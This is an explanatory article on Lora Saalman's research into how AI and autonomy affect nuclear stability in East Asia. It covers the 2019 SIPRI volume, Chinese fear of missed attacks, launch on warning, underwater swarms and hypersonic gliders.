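# Lora Saalman on AI, autonomy and nuclear stability in East Asia

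## Saalman's career and the SIPRI study of AI in East Asia

Lora Saalman is an American scholar of international relations who studies China's nuclear, cyber and advanced conventional weapons and how they affect India, Russia and the United States. She is an Associate Senior Fellow at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a Swedish institute that researches arms and conflict. Her SIPRI profile, *Dr Lora Saalman*, lists this title, but newspapers sometimes use another, such as "senior researcher" in China Daily's *Lora Saalman* (2025). Since 2018 much of her work has concerned artificial intelligence (AI) in and around nuclear forces, and many of her main arguments on the subject appear in a volume she edited for SIPRI in October 2019.

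Saalman has a bachelor's degree in anthropology from the University of Chicago and a master's from the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California. She was the first American to earn a doctorate from the international relations department at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where she did all her coursework in Chinese. According to the Lowy Institute's *Lora Saalman*, she also wrote her dissertation in Chinese, on how changes in US and European export controls affected military modernisation in China and India. She lived in China continuously from 2006 to 2013 and worked for part of that time at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy in Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Lora Saalman* credits her with seven seminar series and more than 50 events there. She then moved to the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US Defense Department institute in Honolulu. Later she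 directed SIPRI's China and Global Security Programme and served as a vice-president of the EastWest Institute, a New York think tank.

### Reading the technical journals

Saalman reads large amounts of Chinese engineering literature and compares it with official documents and conversations with Chinese experts and officers. Saalman (2019) drew on 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books for a chapter on unmanned vehicles in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. For another chapter, on hypersonic gliders, she reviewed more than 300 articles, building on a database of 3,000 papers.

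This method is useful because the Chinese government discloses so little. It publishes defence white papers but does not make clear even whether a given vehicle will carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Engineers, however, publish papers that identify their institute, the problem they are trying to solve and often their funder. Comparing these papers with official texts can reveal what the official texts omit. China's 2015 military strategy used the phrase "rapid response" and the 2019 white paper dropped it, but Saalman still found the idea in the technical writing. Two other contributors to the volume use much the same method to study North Korea, searching the journal of Kim Il Sung University for signs of military interest.

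A journal article shows what an engineer thought worth solving, but not that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has adopted the result. The most sensitive work presumably never reaches a journal. A large number of papers may also reflect fashion as much as policy, since engineers everywhere took up machine learning in the 2010s. Saalman's conversations with PLA generals and admirals provide some of the missing evidence, but she does not name them, so readers have to take her account on trust.

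### Stability, second strikes and machines

The volume uses the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig's definition of strategic stability as a state of affairs in which countries are confident that their adversaries could not undermine their nuclear deterrent. Non-nuclear means of undermining it, such as long-range precision missiles, missile defences and cyberattacks, also count.

Stability in this sense depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When both sides have it, neither gains by firing first or needs to hurry in a crisis. A country that doubts its own second strike has reason to raise its alert level or fire early. This doubt matters especially for China, because its no-first-use policy, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict, requires it to be able to survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate.

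Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment used to warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. Machine learning and autonomy are two kinds of AI technology that might be used in NC3 or in the weapons themselves. In machine learning, a program works out how to do a task from data instead of following rules that someone wrote. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input once activated. The two are often combined, but they don't have to be. A torpedo that follows a simple homing rule has some autonomy but doesn't use machine learning, while a machine-learning program that sorts satellite pictures for an analyst has very little autonomy.

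### The Beijing workshop and the 2019 volume

The book is the second of three regional studies in a two-year SIPRI project; the others cover the Euro-Atlantic region and South Asia. It grew out of a workshop that SIPRI held in Beijing on 6–7 September 2018 with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank. Experts came from China, Japan, South Korea, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. They held panel discussions and then broke into smaller groups to build crisis scenarios.

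Thirteen people wrote for the volume: five from China, three from South Korea, two each from Japan and Russia, and Saalman, the only American. Part I covers the technologies and who is developing them, and Part II covers arms control and strategic stability. Saalman wrote the introduction (chapter 1), the conclusions (chapter 15), chapter 4 on neural networks in hypersonic gliders, and chapter 8 on unmanned platforms. In chapter 8, she argues that Chinese analysts worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm. Three of the Chinese contributors wrote in Chinese, and she translated their work.

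### Asymmetry, with submarines as the example

The chapters' common theme is asymmetry. A weaker nuclear state may see AI as a way to narrow the gap with a stronger one, but may also fear that AI will embolden the stronger state, even to launch a disarming first strike. Saalman calls this a paradox of perceptions, and China's missile submarines show how both perceptions can apply at once.

China still has far fewer warheads. According to a SIPRI estimate reported by The Tribune, it had about 620 in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the combined military stockpiles of all nine nuclear-armed states at about 9,745 warheads, so China has roughly a sixteenth of the total. Submarines protect part of a small arsenal by hiding it, but Chinese experts argue that China's submarines are already hard to hide because they are noisy and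 the South China Sea is shallow.

AI could help the stronger navy find an opponent's submarines. Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, explains that it can improve the collection and processing of a submarine's sound signature, and that unmanned underwater vehicles can move in close to listen. In a hypothetical case, the stronger navy has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of four submarines on patrol, independently of the others. It would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. If better sensors raised the chance per submarine to 90 per cent, it would find all four about 66 per cent of the time. Its leaders might then begin to count on escaping retaliation from the sea, and might therefore press harder in a crisis.

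The weaker navy can use the same technology. Li recommends using AI to make submarines quieter and widen the area in which they operate, and Saalman notes that machine learning could help a country anticipate or confuse a rival's satellites and drones. If such measures reduce the rival's chance of finding each boat to 30 per cent, it finds all four less than 1 per cent of the time. Li also sees a benefit for both sides, because a navy that can tell submarines apart is less likely to sink a nuclear-armed one by mistake while hunting conventional ones.

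No contributor to the volume measures which effect is larger, for submarines or for anything else. The Chinese participants did convey how a country might act on the fear alone. One told the workshop that US advances could turn China's second strike into a "third strike", meaning that China might suffer successive attacks and lose its chance to retaliate. The participant said China would then have to take countermeasures in advance, but maintained that its no-first-use policy had not changed.

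### One AI power or two

Li is more definite about cyberspace. If only one cyber power has advanced AI, it gains in both attack and defence and stability falls, but if its rival has it too, the two can probably deter each other. Li reasons that AI helps defence more than attack, because a serious cyberattack takes long preparation and human cunning, whereas defence is largely sifting data quickly, which machines do well. AI would also help victims identify attackers, which would give potential attackers more to fear.

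Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, accepts only part of this. Machine learning can detect unfamiliar intrusions and respond faster, which strengthens deterrence by denial, the practice of making an attack too difficult to be worth trying. It can also help trace an attack to its source. But attackers can poison the data a defensive program learns from, or find inputs that fool it, so the program itself becomes a new target.

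More interestingly, Liu argues that AI could make cyberattacks harder to attribute. Stuxnet, the computer worm that struck Iranian nuclear facilities, required so much skill and intelligence that investigators could narrow the suspects to a few states. If AI programs can find vulnerabilities and adapt the operation by themselves, a small group could carry out an attack that once took a state. The skill involved would then no longer help identify the attacker, leaving the victim without a clear target for retaliation. This is a problem for Li's two-power balance, which requires each side to know who attacked it. Liu adds that good defensive programs need a lot of data, so states will pool theirs with allies, which may deepen the split of cyberspace into hostile blocs.

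### What counts as stability, and for whom

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wants to change the definition of stability itself. During the cold war the term described a balance between two superpowers in which neither had a motive to launch a first nuclear strike. Cai replies that nuclear weapons protect only a country's core interest, safety from large-scale attack on its home territory, and that a great power has many other interests. Her "complex strategic stability" takes in conventional forces, cyberspace, economic dependence and many more actors. She sorts the influences into technical factors, the behaviour of states, and institutions, and traces five routes by which AI could act on them:

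- its effect on nuclear weapons
- its effect on conventional forces
- its effect on a country's wider strategic strength, including its economy
- the risk that a particular use of AI escalates a conflict
- the anxiety that a rival's progress causes

Cai expects the effects to be negative in most cases, but she also identifies some positive ones. She argues that developing countries now catch up with a new technology within a year or two, which would favour balance. In 1839, the gap between Britain and China was decades or more.

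The wide definition covers things that the narrow one misses, such as an arms race that starts only from fear of falling behind, but it is less precise. Podvig's version can be tested by asking whether each side still trusts its deterrent. Once energy, trade and diplomatic influence all count, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a relationship was stable.

The case for looking beyond nuclear-armed states is stronger in East Asia, where Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons but rely on the US nuclear umbrella. One participant said that every state in the region could count as the equivalent of a nuclear power. The chapters on the Koreas do not support that view as far as technology is concerned. Hwang Ji-Hwan describes South Korea as short of data, investment and expertise for military machine learning, and North Korea as still imitating foreign research. Su Fei, a SIPRI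 researcher, reports that South Korea has a drone unit mainly for reconnaissance of North Korean nuclear and missile sites, which could weaken the North's deterrent. Su also considers whether AI-assisted North Korean cyberattacks could compromise the nuclear command, control and communications systems behind the US umbrella. She concludes, however, that technical constraints limited the implications for nuclear risk as of 2019.

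Arie Koichi, an officer in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, also writes about the Korean peninsula, focusing on incentives. Arie argues that better surveillance threatens North Korea's modest number of missiles, so in extreme circumstances its leaders might fire them rather than risk losing them. This would hold even if North Korea's own AI programme were primitive, because the pressure comes from other countries' surveillance. Arie therefore wants Japan and South Korea to have a say when the nuclear powers discuss these risks. Saalman observes that the Japanese contributors say much about China, Russia and the United States but leave the state of Japan's own military AI unclear.

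### Strategic time pressure

Several authors worry more about speed than about any one weapon. Saalman uses the term "strategic time pressure" for the way faster battlefield decision-making compels military leaders to hand more command and control to machines. Vadim Kozyulin, of the PIR Center in Moscow, describes how programs could first take over data collection, then processing, then some operational functions. Reaction times would shrink at each step, and a rival that still relied on human staff would have to automate or fall behind. In the end, a commander might choose among scenarios drawn up by a program and press a start button. Kozyulin compares this with stock exchanges, where people set priorities and trading programs make thousands of transactions a day.

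Participants at the workshop also made the opposite argument, and some made both. Russian and US participants warned of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, but also pointed out that a machine that digests information faster leaves people more time to check it. A government could use the time saved for verification, but if its rival's weapons have also become faster, there may be no extra time. In 2018 this pressure still lay mostly in the future. A Japanese expert judged that machine learning remained largely at the "observe" stage of the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

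SIPRI (2025) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI to make better and faster decisions. Saalman told China Daily in September 2025 that AI and cyberattacks were accelerating conflicts and leaving less time for communication.

### Why intent is harder than technology

Saalman sees AI as enhancing weapons that often already exist, and she considers the signalling of intent one of the harder problems to solve. In her best example, which does not involve AI, many US analysts believed that Russia planned to escalate a crisis with nuclear weapons in order to end it. That belief seems to have contributed to the call for low-yield submarine-launched weapons in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. Olga Oliker and Andrey Baklitskiy, whom Saalman cites, called this a solution to a "nonexistent problem". The change was not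 aimed mainly at China, but China still had to take into account the new weapons off its coast.

Satellites can photograph a missile or a submarine in port, but inspection cannot reveal how a government intends to use it. Governments also have reasons to stay vague, since uncertainty can make an opponent cautious. So each side judges the other by its hardware. Saalman writes that the United States shapes its deterrent around Chinese and Russian technological advances as well as stated doctrine, which means that a pledge such as no first use reassures less than intended. AI adds more ambiguity. Cai imagines a hacked or jammed reconnaissance drone crashing and the target state mistaking the crash for an attack. Saalman also worries that designers will build their national assumptions into algorithms, often without noticing, where the other side cannot see them and a commander may not either.

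Ranking intent above technology is a judgement, and the two are harder to separate than the ranking implies, because a government with less time to decide also has less time to read a signal correctly.

### Whom the experts speak for

The SIPRI study draws on 13 authors and a two-day workshop that only 10 of them attended, which may limit how much weight its findings can bear. No North Korean wrote a chapter, though by Saalman's account North Korea arguably has the most pervasive fear of decapitation in the region. One of the five Chinese authors worked for SIPRI, and several other contributors held military or official posts, though all wrote in a personal capacity. The most striking remarks, including the one about a "third strike", come from participants whom Saalman identifies only by nationality.

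Experts at such meetings may also be signalling. A Chinese specialist who tells foreigners that US weapons will force China to respond may be describing Chinese planning or hoping to discourage the weapons. Agreement among the chapters is weaker evidence than it looks because many contributors had discussed the subject together and one editor shaped the result. The chapters also disagree in places. Jiang Tianjiao, then at Shanghai International Studies University, thinks that people have probably exaggerated AI's strategic role, and cites a Chinese tradition that puts human beings and political purpose ahead of technology in deciding wars. The volume is good evidence of which arguments specialists were making in 2018 and 2019, but not of how common each argument was, let alone what a government had decided.

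In her closing chapter, Saalman proposes a partial remedy, a matrix that would compare East Asian countries by threat perceptions, strategic culture, geography, alliances and the role of outside and non-state actors, and then check these factors against the technologies under development and the platforms in service. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) follows a similar plan for a different set of countries. It covers posture and norms state by state and weapon systems separately.

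## Fear of a missed attack in Chinese nuclear thinking

In April 2018, Saalman published "Fear of false negatives" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She argued that US analysts mostly fear a false positive, in which a warning system raises an alarm when no attack is under way, while Chinese analysts are much more afraid of a false negative, in which their system fails to detect a real attack, above all a fast, stealthy and precise first strike. She based this contrast on her review of 904 Chinese-language writings and repeated it in chapter 8 of the SIPRI volume.

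A government that fears missing an attack has reason to speed up its decisions and perhaps to adopt launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. Saalman thinks this fear may also lead China to give machines a larger part in command and control, and that this automation could then cause the false alarm that Americans fear.

In an interview later that year (EastWest Institute, *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy*, 2018), Saalman traced the fear to an old Chinese concern that another power's newest weapon could catch the country off guard. She added that Chinese planners also recognise the danger of false positives, especially if someone feeds false information into their systems. Her claim is therefore that a missed attack worries them more than a false alarm.

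### How misses trade off against false alarms

A warning system with imperfect sensors can miss fewer attacks only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a sensor's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in peacetime and on 2 during an attack. Operators choose a threshold, and any reading above it sets off an alarm. Suppose also that one reading in 10,000 comes from a real attack, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the numbers manageable.

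| Alarm threshold | Peacetime readings that set off an alarm | Attack readings missed | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | about 1 in 460 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | about 1 in 5,100 |

Someone who fears missing an attack will prefer the lower of two alarm thresholds, even though it produces more false alarms. Those may be tolerable if an alarm only sends crews to their posts, but they would be disastrous if an alarm led straight to a launch. Most alarms are false even at the higher threshold because attacks are so rare.

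Better sensors ease the trade-off. If attack readings centred on 4 instead of 2, a threshold of 2 would keep both error rates at 2.3 per cent. Saalman writes in chapter 8 that better situational awareness and more reliable retaliatory forces could relieve some of China's insecurity about a surprise attack.

Even with the better sensor, only about one alarm in 230 would be real. It is also unclear how much AI can improve the detection of an event when there are hardly any real examples to learn from. In a June 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, Alex Lewis Richter describes Chinese experts who expect AI to help tell real warnings from false ones, and others who worry that training data is scarce and that adversaries might mislead the program.

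### What the 904 texts can show

In chapter 8 Saalman names some of the institutes that produced the 904 texts, but she does not explain how she chose the texts or how she decided that one expressed fear of a missed attack, and she does not count how many did. She refers to another 400 texts as part of forthcoming work. The subjects she reports, such as fault diagnosis, training simulators and remote-sensing data processing, are fairly ordinary engineering, and she says that none of them is necessarily destabilising.

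Saalman's key sentence on Chinese analysts has no citation. The nearest Chinese source in the footnotes is a 2012 article on building a strategic early warning system. Saalman has read texts that few others have, so the contrast she draws may well be right, but readers of the chapter cannot check it.

The American side of the comparison is supported by even less evidence, because the chapter includes no matching review of US technical papers. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) reports that false positives preoccupy nuclear analysts. But some of the difference Saalman found could be between professions, since policy analysts naturally focus on accidental war, while engineers in any country spend much of their time trying to detect faint targets.

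Chinese authors also write about false alarms. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe studies by military researchers on what causes false alarms in infrared warning satellites and how to suppress them. They also cite a 2021 article in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, whose author used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automating nuclear retaliation. Li Xiang, the shipbuilding engineer who wrote chapter 2 of the SIPRI volume, also discusses the 1983 case, in which a Soviet satellite wrongly reported an attack and human judgement averted a crisis. Li concludes that people must keep ultimate control of nuclear weapons.

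Most of this writing came after Saalman's review, so it does not refute her finding, which Richter and Tom rely on. They also report that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defence University, has a good deal on rapid response and very little on false alarms. The emphasis Saalman described therefore seems real, though probably less one-sided than in her summary.

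Such texts may not reveal what planners think. Kulacki (2024) argues in *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article* that satellite pictures can establish that China is building hundreds of missile silos, but that looking for the reason in Chinese publications is less objective. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on how AI fits into its concept of future warfare. Ji (2025) is more hopeful about open sources in *Tracking the DF Express*, and credits them, including satellite imagery, with insights such as the discovery of 119 silos under construction.

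Writings are most useful when physical evidence can confirm them. For example, an engineer's paper on missile detection is stronger evidence if the government then builds the radar.

### Finding and hiding mobile missiles

Li gives the volume's most concrete account of why AI worries Chinese specialists. China has long relied on mobile missiles, which discourage an attack because the attacker cannot be sure of destroying them all. Li calls this "first-strike uncertainty". If a US program could learn from images where the launchers deploy, which routes they take and where they fire from, that uncertainty would disappear. China would then have to put its weapons on higher alert, and both sides would be more inclined to strike first.

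Li cites a 2017 University of Missouri study as evidence of progress. Researchers trained a program on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites and then used it to search for such sites in China. The search took 42 minutes, compared with nearly 60 hours for a person, and was about 90 per cent accurate, though camouflaged sites were harder for it to detect. But air-defence sites are prepared positions that stay in place, while a missile launcher can drive away after the satellite has passed. The study is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up searching, but weak evidence that anyone can follow a launcher continuously, which a disarming strike would require.

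Some Chinese experts doubt that the threat is serious. According to a 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies* cited by Richter, drones have shorter ranges than ballistic missiles, their conventional warheads cannot do much damage to reinforced silos, and launchers in mountain caves and submarines in the oceans would still be hidden.

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued in an August 2018 report that AI could both help and harm nuclear stability. Their institute, Tsinghua CISS, lists the report in English as *Uncertainties* (2020), and Saalman summarises it at length in her 2026 survey. On the hopeful side, Chen and Zhu reason that when nuclear powers distrust each other and cannot guess each other's intentions, better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information. They add that a country can strengthen its silos to withstand a first strike, and that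 AI could help verify disarmament.

Chen and Zhu, however, point out that AI could cause trouble just by making retaliation less credible, even if a disarming strike remained uncertain. Leaders would then come under more pressure to strike first, or countries might rush unsafe AI systems into service to keep up. The two foresee an eventual choice between attacking too early and losing the war. This is close to Saalman's two errors, and they seem to fear both.

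They also describe defences that do not depend on firing early, such as deceiving the enemy or attacking its detection devices. Li similarly recommends camouflage and using AI to plan missile routes around the patterns of satellite surveillance. These measures matter for Saalman's argument because a missed warning is much less harmful if the missiles survive the attack. Fear of a missed attack could therefore lead China to hide its missiles better as easily as it could lead to launch on warning.

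### Underwater vehicles and swarms

Another possible response is to monitor the forces that might carry out the attack. Much of chapter 8 concerns Chinese research on unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles, including swarms of machines that coordinate their movements. Lin Yang, of the Shenyang Institute of Automation, reportedly confirmed in 2018 that China was developing a series of extra-large underwater vehicles. Lin had earlier developed the country's first autonomous underwater vehicle that could operate below 6 kilometres, and was chief scientist of the 912 Project, a classified programme that reportedly aimed to have new military underwater robots ready by 2021. In her 2026 survey, Saalman includes underwater vehicles among the systems China has produced.

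Swarms appeal to the weaker side because they are cheap. Saalman compares them to decoys that overwhelm a missile defence, and to guerrilla tactics against large and expensive US platforms. Richter reports that Chinese analysts have considered stationing underwater vehicles at choke points on the way to missile submarines' patrol areas and having them follow any submarine they find. If this worked reliably, the United States could lose confidence in its own submarines, a danger Shanahan raises in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Chinese sceptics reply that no navy could deploy enough vehicles to cover the necessary area.

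Saalman is particularly concerned that China could use swarms to track and possibly intercept submarines carrying the low-yield missiles that the United States proposed in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. A submarine's crew could not easily tell whether an approaching vehicle had been sent to follow or attack it, and a collision might look like the start of an attack. The Chinese operators might also be unable to recall the vehicle because, as Li notes, underwater communication is difficult.

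She cites no Chinese plan for intercepting these submarines, so this part of the scenario is her inference from the swarm research and the US proposals. The risk of collision is better supported, since it requires only that more unmanned vehicles operate near more warships in crowded and disputed waters. Saalman (2020) repeated the warning in a talk at the East-West Center in Honolulu and added that a collision could be intentional.

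### "Rapid response" and launch on warning

Launch on warning is the most consequential policy that Saalman connects with China's fear of missing an attack. In 2019 she referred only to "alleged" Chinese discussions of it. There was little evidence in official language, since the 2019 white paper did not include the phrase "rapid response", which had been used in 2015.

The phrase "rapid response" returned in November 2025, when the Chinese government described building nuclear forces with capabilities in "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response" in a white paper on arms control. Saalman was evidently right not to read much into its omission in 2019. The phrase is ambiguous, because it could mean moving a launcher out of its garrison quickly or firing before the enemy's missiles land. In the 2018 interview, Saalman called it vague enough to cover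 a range of capabilities and aims. The Arms Control Association found no explicit explanation in the white paper of the logic behind China's changing forces, nor any acknowledgement of how fast they are growing.

In 2019, Saalman wrote that China was expanding its nuclear arsenal at "a relatively modest pace". *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), describes it as the fastest-growing in the world. China's warning system has also grown. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military, which Richter and Tom summarise, China now has several large radar stations and a set of infrared satellites to detect incoming intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon judges that these would let China launch a counterstrike before the first enemy warhead explodes, a posture it calls "early warning counterstrike".

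Other evidence supports this. Saalman cites a 2024 report by Wood, Stone and Corbett for a US Air Force research institute, which concludes that orders in a nuclear campaign would probably go directly from China's top military commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. The 2020 textbook treats rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert as requirements for the future force. In November 2025, a National Defence University publication praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

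Taken together, this is good evidence that China is acquiring the ability to launch on warning, but it does not prove that its leaders have decided they would do so in a crisis. Such a decision would be in tension with China's no-first-use policy, because a "retaliation" against a false alarm would be a first strike.

It is harder to show that fear of a missed attack is the reason for China's early warning counterstrike posture. Early warning satellites and radars detect ballistic missiles, which have bright rocket plumes and predictable paths. But Saalman says Chinese analysts dread a stealthy, precise attack, which might come from cruise missiles, stealth bombers or the non-nuclear prompt-strike weapons that the United States was developing. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much weaker infrared signals, and Richter and Tom judge that the PLA wants to detect them mainly to shoot them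 down, not as a basis for nuclear retaliation. The posture therefore leaves much of the original fear unaddressed, and China may have other reasons for it, such as protecting its new silos, which cannot move.

In SIPRI's more recent *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), Saalman and her co-authors write that fear of being left behind in technology may push a nuclear-armed state to automate more of its forces or adopt launch on warning. This is a different motive, which applies to any such state and does not depend on a particularly Chinese attitude to false negatives.

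Automating the launch decision itself has the least support. In 2018 Saalman saw no sign that China would put AI directly into a nuclear weapon platform, and she called its possible role in Chinese command and control "opaque at best". She had found almost nothing in the technical journals about keeping a human in the loop, but was encouraged to hear a Chinese speaker at a Beijing security forum insist on it. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to maintain automated retaliation. A larger role for AI in processing warning data is much easier to imagine. Elsa Kania, in Nautilus Institute's *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, suggests that China may be more open to new technology than other nuclear powers because it is still building its warning system and has less old equipment to work around.

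### Safeguards against false alarms

A warning posture is safer if one faulty sensor cannot trigger a launch. The United States uses a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two different types of sensor, normally infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an incoming missile. China now has both types and could adopt the same rule. Richter and Tom think it probably has not, but caution that outsiders cannot be highly confident either way.

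Their main reason is Chinese interest in data fusion, in which a program combines readings from several sensors into one assessment. Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang, for instance, proposed a fused system to recognize ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Fusion can cancel out random errors, but it may leave officers unable to see which sensor detected what.

The invented sensor from the earlier example shows why this is tempting. If two independent sensors must both read above 2, false alarms fall from 2.3 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, but missed attacks rise from 50 to 75 per cent. Averaging the two readings and setting the threshold at about 2.3 gives the same rate of false alarms but misses only 67 per cent of attacks. For a government that is especially afraid of a miss, the average is the better choice as long as both sensors work. But if one breaks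 in peacetime and reads 10, the average will almost certainly set off an alarm, whereas the two-sensor rule will do so only if the working sensor also reads above 2, which has a 2.3 per cent chance.

Most of the other safeguards proposed in recent Chinese writing are also technical, such as comparing several scans before declaring a target or identifying natural sources of radiation that interfere with satellite detection. Richter and Tom found few proposals for political or procedural checks that might slow a response. One partial exception is Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua. He argued in 2024 that false alarms will become more likely if all major powers raise the readiness of their nuclear forces.

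Richter and Tom face the same difficulty Saalman did with her 904 texts, because China could have a strict two-source rule that no engineer would mention in a journal. Richter and Tom suggest evidence that would change their minds, for example that fused results only advise the operators, or that separate programs assess the satellite and radar data before anyone combines them.

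## Prompt global strike, hypersonic gliders and neural networks

Chinese analysts who write about a fast, precise first strike often have in mind Conventional Prompt Global Strike (CPGS), the US programme for non-nuclear weapons that can hit distant targets very quickly. Its original goal was to reach anywhere in the world within an hour. Saalman studied Chinese reactions to CPGS well before she turned to AI. She published a Carnegie paper on China and the US Nuclear Posture Review in 2011 and a book chapter on missile defence in 2013. In November 2013 she spoke in Washington about Chinese views of CPGS. Carnegie Endowment's *China's Views on Prompt Global Strike* (2013), the notice for her talk, explains that Beijing did not fully trust US assurances that CPGS would be a niche capability.

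Saalman gave her fullest account in *Prompt Global Strike* (April 2014). The paper drew on a cross-section of 1,000 Chinese articles, including every one she had found that mentioned the programme.

### The spear and the shield

Chinese writers compare CPGS to a spear and American missile defence to a shield. The characters for spear and shield together form *maodun*, the Chinese word for "contradiction". A country with both could attack first and then shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation, a condition that Chinese analysts call "absolute security".

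An example with invented numbers shows how conventional strikes and missile defences work together. Suppose a country has 50 missiles that can reach the United States, a conventional attack would destroy 80 per cent of them, and US interceptors could stop up to eight. Then 42 missiles would get through if the United States used only the interceptors, 10 if it used only the attack, and two if it used both. If a country with 500 missiles lost the same share, 92 would still get through, and the attacker would have needed roughly ten times as many weapons. The 80 per cent figure is doubtful, because an attacker would first have to find the mobile launchers.

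Many of the Chinese authors Saalman read thought that conventional weapons were in one way more threatening than nuclear ones, because a US president would be more willing to use them. This worry grew after the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. Chinese experts came to see CPGS and missile defence as replacements for nuclear weapons, and reasoned that deep nuclear cuts would leave the United States dominant and take away the weaker side's equaliser. Researchers at one Beijing institute wrote that nuclear weapons had become "decorative" by comparison.

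A conventional attack on China's nuclear missiles would also strain its no-first-use pledge. Although nobody would have used a nuclear weapon, China might be about to lose its own, and its leaders would have to decide whether to retaliate with the missiles they had left. Saalman points out that if they did, the trigger for retaliation would be the target of the attack and no longer the type of weapon used. The problem would be worse if China's conventional and nuclear forces shared command posts, since an attack meant for one would damage the other.

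Chinese authors often overestimated the American programme. They counted spaceplanes and experimental scramjets (air-breathing hypersonic engines) as part of it, and kept studying cancelled projects because they believed that US military programmes never truly end. Saalman noted in 2014 that none of the technology then receiving significant US funding would meet the one-hour goal. Chinese planners were thus preparing partly for a threat they expected to appear later, which helps explain why American descriptions of the current programme did little to reassure them.

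By then China was developing its own hypersonic glide vehicle, a weapon that separates from a rocket and then glides and manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. China tested the vehicle, which US officials called the WU-14 and later the DF-ZF, on 9 January 2014. Saalman thought it could strengthen or weaken stability. A glider that could get past US defences would be stabilising because it would make China's retaliation more certain. But Chinese experts described prompt strike as a weapon for attacking first, and they might come to think of their own gliders in the same way. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Conventional Challenges to Strategic Stability*, China followed the US example in hypersonic technology, which made Washington suspicious of Chinese intentions.

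### Which warhead?

*Factoring Russia into the US–Chinese Equation on Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (Saalman, 2017) compared the warheads that gliders might carry. Russia had reportedly tested its glider on an intercontinental missile and might mount it on a new heavy one to defeat US missile defences, so a nuclear warhead was the most likely choice. Discussion of putting China's DF-ZF on medium- and intermediate-range missiles suggested a regional, conventional role, but China had not committed itself. In her later work, Saalman places China between Russia's emphasis on nuclear warheads and the American focus on conventional ones.

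She expected China to move towards the Russian position. Of the 1,675 Chinese texts on gliders she had collected, 872 mentioned Russia, and about a quarter of the technical studies focused on US missile defences. In a chapter with Zhao Tong, then at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center (Zhao and Saalman, in *Calculus on Missile Defence and Hypersonic Glide*), she argues that Chinese researchers increasingly identified with Russia, and that China, like Russia, might target missile defences and arm its gliders with nuclear warheads.

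The evidence for Russian influence is fairly thin. Engineers routinely survey foreign programmes at the start of a paper, so a mention of Russia may not indicate much influence. Saalman also thinks it was no coincidence that China tested its glider in April 2016 only days after Russia did. But a flight test takes far longer than that to prepare, so China could hardly have been responding to the Russian launch unless it knew the date well in advance. The shared worry about US missile defence is better documented. Chinese analysts, like Russian ones, draw little distinction between regional defences and defences of the American homeland, because they expect radars in Japan or South Korea to help with both.

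The defender has little time to judge whether a glider carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. At Mach 5, about 6,100 kilometres an hour, a glider covers 2,000 kilometres in about 20 minutes, and at twice that speed it takes about 10. Satellites can detect the rocket's plume and radar may pick up the glider, but neither can identify the warhead. The target is also uncertain because a glider can turn, whereas computers can predict quite early where a ballistic missile will land. Leaders who wrongly assume that the warhead is conventional lose their chance to act before a nuclear explosion, while leaders who wrongly assume that it is nuclear may respond to a conventional attack on an airfield by starting a nuclear war.

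This ambiguity is more dangerous when American weapons are flying towards China than the other way round. The United States could wait for the impact, since a few gliders cannot destroy its submarines at sea, but a government that doubts its ability to launch a second strike has less reason to wait.

Gliders were supposed to help with this problem. Under George W. Bush, the United States considered putting conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles, but other countries might have been unable to tell them from nuclear ones. Research then shifted towards gliders, which fly differently from ballistic missiles. That difference helps only if gliders are known to be conventional. Russia's plans for nuclear gliders and China's silence about what its own will carry have made that less certain.

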